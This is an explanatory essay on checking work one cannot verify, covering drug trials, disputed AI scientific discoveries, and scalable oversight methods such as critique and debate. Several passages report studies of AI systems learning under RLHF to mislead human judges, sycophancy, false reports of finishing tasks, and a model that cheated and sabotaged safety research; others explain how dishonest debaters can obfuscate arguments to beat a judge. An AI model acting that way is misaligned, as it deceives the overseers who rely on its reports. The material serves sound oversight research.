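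Insilico decided to skip Phase 2b, the larger trial that usually comes next, and go straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. In September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient, and called this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030. Based on the averages in the table, a drug entering Phase 3 has a slightly better than even chance of approval. Rentosertib's chance may be lower, because most drugs at that stage have more Phase 2 evidence.

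Even a successful Phase 3 trial might rely on a surrogate for survival. IPF trials usually measure loss of lung capacity over about a year, because measuring survival would require many more patients or much more time.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and 3,000 people take it in a trial. The chance that none of them has liver failure because of the drug is

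(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74.

If a drug caused liver failure in one in 10,000 people who took it, a trial that gave it to 3,000 people would have about a three in four chance of including no cases. If half of the 3,000 took a placebo, that chance would rise to 86 per cent. Yet if a million people later took the drug, about 100 of them would suffer liver failure. By the rule of three, a trial would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

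One case of liver failure might not be enough, either. If a few patients in a trial would have had liver failure anyway, doctors could easily put an extra case down to chance. Warning signs, such as raised liver enzymes in patients who feel well, can help, but people still have to decide how seriously to take them. About 2,500 people took the diabetes drug troglitazone in its trials, and none had liver failure, though some had raised enzymes. The drug went on sale in the United States in 1997, and its maker withdrew it in 2000 after dozens of reports of liver failure.

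The same calculation shows how little the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib could reveal about safety. Only 54 people took the drug, so a side effect that affects 1 person in 100 had a 58 per cent chance of not appearing. Phase 3 will be much better at detecting such side effects, but the rarest will emerge only after approval, if at all. A trial that finds no serious harm can still have missed some, just as a clean report on a piece of software can miss faults. But the number of patients is known, unlike the share of code that a model understood, so anyone can calculate which harms the trial was likely to miss.

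### Repeats with no known function

In the drug trials, people know what they hope to see, but nobody could yet judge the significance of a biological finding that Anthropic announced in September 2026. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's biologists asked Claude, in one research brief, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents then worked without human input for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes from a database, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

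One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, in the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. A partner gene sits nearby. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the new enzyme family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

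Anyone with the sequence can confirm by looking that the repeats exist. Experiments are needed to learn what the repeats do, and so far the results are limited. The repeats produce distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8 per cent of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That suggests the RNAs have some use, but the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on them. In mid-October, after Anthropic posted a new version of its preprint, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported that the function was still unknown and that nobody had shown any gene editing.

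The pattern's function could stay unknown for a long time. Researchers in Japan described the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, and an experiment showed 20 years later that they protect bacteria from viruses. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Most odd patterns in DNA lead to nothing comparable, so the resemblance to CRISPR is little more than a reason to do experiments.

Whether the finding was new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work, kept in a private Claude account, contained "essentially the same finding". As Recul recounts, Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them,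 according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The agent had searched the literature before filing its report, but a search of published papers cannot establish that a finding is new, because it might already be in an unpublished thesis.

### New materials that may not have been new

An earlier dispute shows that people can misread an experiment even when it works. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders. The team chose 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published papers proposed recipes, and robots mixed the ingredients and heated them in furnaces. The robots then X-rayed the products, and AI models identified the compounds in them from the scattered X-rays. The team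 reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results. In 2024 Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues published an analysis of every reported product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their two main criticisms were that the automated reading of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had mostly ignored disorder. The calculations put each element in its own fixed position in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists already know. Palgrave and colleagues thought this was true of about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

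Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software did, but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The critics have the better case on whether the compounds were new. The robots did make the powders, and the X-ray patterns did not depend on what anyone hoped to find. But the interpretation was weak, because the software searched for the predicted compound and accepted patterns that a known one could also explain.

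A similar dispute followed in 2025. Microsoft researchers presented MatterGen, an AI model that designs materials, and made one of its designs, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, to show that the method worked. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the product was a disordered compound that other chemists had reported in 1972 and that was in the model's training data. A requester who only wanted a material with the right hardness might not mind, but one who had asked for a new material would have needed a crystallographer to check whether it was new.

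### Short requests and slow tests

Drug testing makes up for much of what a one-sentence request leaves out. Regulators require evidence of safety, for example, even if the requester forgot to mention it. Testing is also an unusually independent check on the AI's answer, because a persuasive explanation may help a molecule get into a trial but cannot change how many patients die. People still choose what the trial measures, though, so a persuasive argument for a bad surrogate endpoint could do harm.

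Because the check is so slow, the quality of the candidates matters a lot. At the success rates in the table, companies need about 12.7 candidates entering Phase 1 for each approved drug. If better choices of target raised the Phase 2 success rate from 28.9 to 40 per cent, they would need about 9.2. Asking for ten times as many molecules of the same quality would not help in the same way, because the number of patients and laboratories available to test them is limited.

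Shortening the request does little to improve the candidates, because most failures come from facts about the body that neither the requester nor the AI knew. A longer request could help, for example by telling the AI which kinds of molecule had already damaged the liver.

The independent check also protects only people who wait for its results. No law requires anything like a Phase 3 trial for a research molecule or a new battery material, so someone who wants one can stop at a predicted binding score or an automated X-ray analysis if it looks good enough to them.

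## Why selection by people who cannot check favours convincing errors

A laboratory test can reject a molecule however promising its design looked. A requester who cannot judge an answer has no such test and has to go by other things, such as how well the answer reads and whether it fits what they already believe. They will reject only the bad answers whose faults they can see, so the bad answers they accept are the convincing ones.

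Suppose an AI produces 1,000 answers to hard questions and 100 of them are right. The judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. That makes 90 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so only a third of the accepted answers are right. In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of all the answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

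The judge's selection helps, since an answer picked at random would be right only a tenth of the time, but the remaining errors are harder to find. If the judge rejects every wrong answer with a fault they can see, they reject 720 of the 900 wrong answers and accept the 180 whose faults they cannot see. These convincing errors made up a fifth of the wrong answers before the selection and all of them afterwards, so rereading the accepted answers will not help this judge much.

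The share of accepted answers that are right falls as the judge accepts more wrong ones. If the judge accepts half of the wrong answers, only one accepted answer in six is right. Longer tasks can raise the false acceptance rate. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that looked at an agent's last few screenshots and decided whether it had completed a computer task. The judges' false acceptance rate rose from 20 to 37 per cent once the agent's work ran past 16 steps, because the final screenshots could not confirm everything that came before. In the example, that increase would reduce the share of accepted answers that are right from 33 to 21 per cent.

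Harder questions also make the problem worse, because fewer of the answers are right to begin with. If only 1 per cent are right, about 4 per cent of the answers the original judge accepts are right. Low success rates are realistic for work at the limit of a model's ability. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used 16 AI proofs from the second round of the First Proof challenge, after leaving out one especially error-prone system, and mathematicians who refereed the proofs found 13 of them flawed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the more attempts a model needed before an answer passed an imperfect check, the more likely that answer was to be wrong.

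An experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly errors make a checker less useful. A small model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and about 21 per cent of its answers were right. A perfect checker could pick a right answer for 77 per cent of the questions. When the researchers reversed a random 10 per cent of the checker's verdicts, this fell to 53 per cent, and when they reversed 30 per cent, it fell to 29 per cent. Even the 10 per cent error rate matters a lot on hard questions, because if only one of the 32 answers is right, the checker will accept about three wrong ones as well. A checker that looked only at the answer's format, much as someone might judge a proof by its layout, did no better than picking at random.

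Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to accept a wrong answer that would fool most judges. If an error fools 60 per cent of judges, a majority vote accepts it 65 per cent of the time with three judges and 75 per cent with eleven.

The formula does not include the length of the request. If a shorter request raised p from 10 to 12 per cent, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise from 33 to 38 per cent. Halving the judge's false acceptance rate, with p still at 10 per cent, would raise that share from 33 to 50 per cent.

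### How well people judge answers they could not produce

The best-known early evidence comes from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34 per cent correctly, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would get 25 per cent right.

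Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited more than 420 people online for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). On questions from the hardest part of GPQA, individuals scored 38 per cent and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 68 per cent. The researchers also took the questions from several sources on which the model was least confident, and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy on these questions rose from 28 to 38 per cent, but people adopted good suggestions more readily than they caught bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the model had been right and by only 5 points, which could be chance, where it had been wrong.

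Judging an answer may still be easier than producing one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well high school graduates could judge answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates knew some science but could not solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different supporting material. The table gives the groups' acceptance rates, with the rate for wrong answers calculated from the published accuracy. The last column applies those rates to the example in which 10 per cent of the answers are right.

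| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 11% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 12% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 12% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 13% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 14% |

These judges would do barely better than picking an answer at random. Palod and colleagues conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because both raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. With about 100 judgments of each kind per group, differences of a few points are weak evidence of an effect, but people did not judge well whatever they were shown.

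Expertise helps but does not solve the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. But when they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 65 per cent of the time.

Experts also use shortcuts that work less well on AI output. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe a "smell test" that mathematicians apply before they check a proof line by line. The test works fairly well on human proofs, because a writer's lack of good intuition tends to show in superficial features of the proof. AI-generated mathematics can look flawless and still contain a basic mistake, since training has made it resemble correct proofs. Conversely, a referee in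 *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) called one AI proof essentially flawless on a technical level, but so unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

### Selection repeated in training

A requester selects once, but training repeats the selection many times. In a very simple model of this, the developer keeps the answers that the judge accepts, and the AI then produces its next answers in the same proportions. The judge always accepts convincing errors, always rejects visible ones and still rejects a tenth of the right answers. Starting from the 1,000 answers in the example, this gives:

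| Rounds of selection | Answers that are right | Answers the judge would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% |
| 1 | 33% | 97% |
| 5 | 25% | 98% |
| 10 | 16% | 98% |
| 20 | 6% | 99% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes the visible errors. After that, right answers slowly disappear, because the judge rejects some of them but none of the convincing wrong ones. Someone who watched only the approval rate would think training had gone well throughout. Real training is less mechanical, since a model may learn general skills from the right answers or find convincing errors that were not in the first batch.

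Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this effect with human judges. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs. They trained two versions of the story model, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then paid 35 people to judge the story answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program.

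| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the answers were right. The story models had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote before training, but afterwards some passed every test the judge tried, and the code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

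However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They report in their full analysis on ICLR Blogposts that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories. The story model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could only reward answers that sounded right. When they repeated the general-preference version with a newer model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

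The original results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the model and the judge the information they need. They are better evidence about a judge who has to reward arguments they cannot check, which is closer to the requester's position. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows how strongly training on human approval encourages models to mislead people, but they do not dispute that it creates an incentive to do so.

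Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar effect with an AI judge. Small Qwen3 models answered school mathematics questions, judged their own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained on those judgments. Zhou measured accuracy against a separate answer key that was not used in this training. For one model, the judge's approval rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, the gap between approval and accuracy did not widen in this way.

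Accuracy was so low because Zhou had stopped the models from working through the problems in steps. When they could reason, they began at about 84 per cent accuracy, and after training, the judge's approval exceeded their accuracy by only 9 points. This gap can be no larger than the share of wrong answers, so it must be small for a model that is nearly always right. The risk is greatest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

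When Zhou's judge had to give its own answer before assessing another, it accepted about 1 per cent of wrong answers instead of 72 per cent. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems itself. A requester who cannot solve the problem has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

### Right answers marked wrong

A judge who knows less than the model will also reject some right answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. Most of the problems would take a leading specialist about a day or less, and their answers were hard to guess but easy to compare with the expert's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the organisers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers to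 all of these problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

The problem is common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six widely used sets of questions. In three of them, the auditors examined 152 cases in which the grader had marked GPT-5.6 Sol wrong, and the model was at fault in only four. The rest were due to wrong reference answers, badly worded questions or faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

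In those three sets, the auditors looked only at questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, so they could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. This limitation matters less in TheoPhysEval, because two mistaken calculations are unlikely to give the same unusual number.

When a model is more reliable than its judge, a rejection is more likely to come from the judge's mistake than from the model's. Suppose the model is right 98 per cent of the time and the answer key 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. On about 12 of every 100 questions, only one of the two will be right, and on about 10 of those it will be the model, so someone who trusted the key would reject mostly correct answers.

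These rejections also weaken the selection. In the example, if the judge accepted only 45 per cent of right answers instead of 90 per cent, only a fifth of the accepted answers would be right. In training, the model would learn to avoid some correct answers and to repeat the judge's mistakes. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user already thinks, is a familiar form of this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy increase after training on human feedback, though it is often unclear whether the learned reward or the training method is the cause.

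### Errors in AI safety research

The consequences could be serious if the answer is a judgment about whether an AI is safe. Some researchers hope to use AI agents to work out how to align the next, more capable generation of AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this could lead people to release a dangerous system by mistake, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and people's judgments about it are systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to judge how well a laboratory test predicts its later behaviour.

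Human research on such questions contains undetected errors as well. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why AI research may contain more of them.

Training an AI on human feedback favours research that looks correct to human reviewers, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think training optimises AI work for approval more strongly.

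AI agents may also make mistakes that people do not expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. This kind of error can be easy to fix once somebody notices it.

People may be unable to follow some arguments. An agent might use new concepts, or rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read, and reviewers then could not find an error even if they looked in the right place.

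AI research may be more correlated than human research, because many agents share the same weights, training data and methods. If ten papers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, they could all be wrong one time in five. A safety assessment that treated those papers as independent would be far too confident, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper were correct.

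In most sciences, later experiments expose many of the errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues fear that an error about alignment might go unnoticed until someone had released a dangerous system. They argue persuasively about what could go wrong, but they do not measure whether AI research contains more undetected errors than human research. They cite evidence that models misreport their work. For instance, GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. But they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

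### Whether good habits carry over

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training on tasks that a program can check. A model trained this way might learn to test its own steps, look for counterexamples and admit when it has failed. If those habits carried over to work that nobody could check, the model's answers could be better than the judges' own.

Some evidence suggests that a model can do better than its training signal. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model on language tasks, so it had not copied all of its mistakes. But nobody had selected those mistakes for being convincing. Results were also worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred.

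In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other situations, including by sabotaging safety research. Training on checkable tasks is therefore safer when the checks are hard to cheat.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks is enough. Models already write well, although no program can define good writing exactly. But people can recognise good writing and so give useful feedback on it, so the models' success at writing doesn't show that they will do well where human feedback is unreliable. Chandra and colleagues describe a possible gap between the two kinds of task in physics. In their experience, agents that solved nearly every problem they were set were poor at choosing interesting problems or switching to a better one. The researchers say they cannot quantify this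 and that others may have had different experiences.

A more direct test of carry-over would use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest such tasks for a different purpose, comparing oversight methods. Researchers could train a model only on other, checkable work, give it these tasks, and have experts look for errors that the non-experts missed. Good results would support relying on the model for similar work, but would be weaker evidence about tasks that are too hard for the experts as well.

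## Using other AI systems to check an answer

A requester who cannot judge an answer can ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in it. Most scalable oversight methods start this way. The second request can be as short as the first, but if the two systems disagree, the requester has two answers they cannot judge. These methods are therefore designed to reduce the disagreement to a small question that a person can settle.

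### Critique

In critique, one model gives an answer, a second lists possible errors in it, and a person decides which are real. This works well when errors are hard to find but easy to confirm, which Paul Christiano thought was usually true of flaws in software. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which criticisms written by models helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. It also cites a 2024 fact-checking study in which models' explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing errors.

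A critic may also raise a false objection that the person cannot assess. The obvious remedy is to let the first model reply.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it concerns something the judge can check.

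Suppose a model called Alice claims that eight invoices add up to £190, and a model called Bob says this is wrong. Alice has to divide her claim into two parts, Bob chooses the part he disputes, and they repeat this until one invoice is left.

| Round | Alice's claim | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoices 1–4 total £90 and invoices 5–8 total £100 | Invoices 5–8 |
| 2 | Invoices 5–6 total £50 and invoices 7–8 total £50 | Invoices 7–8 |
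| 3 | Invoice 7 is £5 and invoice 8 is £45 | Invoice 8 |

The judge opens invoice 8, sees that it is for £35, and declares Bob the winner. Before that, the judge only has to check that each pair of figures adds up to the total Bob disputed. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong, so Bob has something to dispute in every round. If her total is right, she can give correct figures every time and Bob's objections will fail. A debate about a million invoices would take 20 rounds and still require the judge to open only one invoice.

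In a faster version, called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step at once and Bob points to the one he disputes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation with s simple steps, the judge needs to read at most about log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a billion steps, that is 33 bits, of which 30 identify the disputed step and three give its two inputs and claimed result. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the wrong step.

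Debates about code could narrow in a similar way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system uses a different version. The judge only has to look up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

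### Questioning a more powerful prover

Debate is related to interactive proofs, which complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a computationally weak verifier questions a powerful prover whose answers may be false. The verifier chooses some questions at random, so it will probably catch a prover that defends a false claim, whatever the prover's strategy.

For example, suppose a prover multiplies two grids of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and reports the result as C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications. To check C, the verifier picks a random list r of a thousand zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. This takes at most about three million multiplications. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so checking with 20 random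 lists reduces the chance of missing the error to about one in a million.

Random checks work so well here because the mathematics makes a single error show up in many of the possible questions, which seldom happens in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and violates one, an organiser would have to check 190 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding the violation. If it violated 20, checking 27 would give about the same chance of finding at least one.

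Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person checking. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. If a person carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, and one failed check means rejection, a true claim's chance of acceptance could be as low as 82 per cent after ten checks and 55 per cent after 30. A question counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, so asking a chatbot to clarify its answer does not count.

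### Obfuscated arguments

In the invoice debate, Bob could add up the invoices to find which half of Alice's claim was wrong. In a harder argument, a debater may be unable to find the error, even if they know the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it when they tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges.

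Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot be sure of picking a false one without finding a factor. If they guess and continue, they will almost certainly end up disputing a small range that contains no factors, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

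Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were harder to spot. A dishonest debater builds one by finding a claim that would help their answer, sounds like something an honest person would say, and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the claim and repeats the process. Eventually they either are defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support their answer. They don't need to know which assumptions are false, and their opponent may not know either.

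Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones, because they are often long too, and one mistake could ruin them. In either case, one side says the argument is probably sound and the other says it probably contains an error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few.

One response is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

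### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues takes a different approach. Their second debater, the estimator, does not have to find the error and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate has four steps:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover divides the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
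3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They divide that subclaim in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

The prover gains points for correctly saying whether an estimate is too high or too low and loses points for getting this wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimate's error. In the last round, the person's judgment determines the size of that error. In earlier rounds, the protocol checks whether the estimate for a claim agrees with the estimates for its parts. The prover also earns points at the start, with more points the more the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

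Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover may pick one subclaim and say that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times in ten it gains 10 points, but the other time it loses 90, so on average it gains nothing. The prover would have to know which subclaim is false to win, so hiding the error no longer helps it.

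Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, using not much more computing power than the prover. If the prover can almost always find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer correctly, and training reaches the equilibrium of this game, the prover's answers will be correct on nearly all questions.

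An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. Overturning the claim would require serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. For a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so the same doubt about each step guarantees nothing.

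The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments. Its guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes the person's final judgment is correct. In the proof, the estimator's work can grow by a factor of eight with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover has to keep the number of subclaims small. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

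The same three then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive or picks a random part to dispute. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then fail to support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of those. If she says that only 50 papers support it, she may be wrong about just one, but Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

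Debate saves more work when each paper rests on others. Three levels of 99 papers give 970,299 items at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false item in one debate, and about 190 debates raise that to 95 per cent. Li and colleagues also remove the averaging, so that honesty is each debater's best strategy on each individual question, whatever the other does. However, they prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for it, so arguments that depend on every step still take a lot of work to check.

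### Experiments with people

The theory assumes that the judge's answers are correct, so experiments are needed to find out how well real judges do. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering hard questions. People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which seemed encouraging for scalable oversight.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts. On general knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they did not.

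A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking anything. Suppose the person knows 30 per cent of the answers, and the model is right on 70 per cent of all questions and on the same share of those the person cannot answer. Together they score 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 per cent. But oversight requires the person to catch the model's errors on questions they could not have answered alone, and here they never do.

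The reanalysis does not explain everything. The messages themselves may have done no harm, because people probably sent more of them when questions were harder. The original study also asked about stories that people had no time to read in full. The strategy would have been useless for those questions, and the number of messages made no clear difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions while chatting with an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, while people using it scored 69 per cent. Those who also saw a short argument for each answer scored 73 per cent, which was not clearly different from the model's own score.

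People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The two groups scored 73 and 74 per cent, so they would have done as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

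Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." A requester makes a similar mistake by treating a security review that found no problems as proof of safety. Experts also thought that, for the questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39 per cent of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

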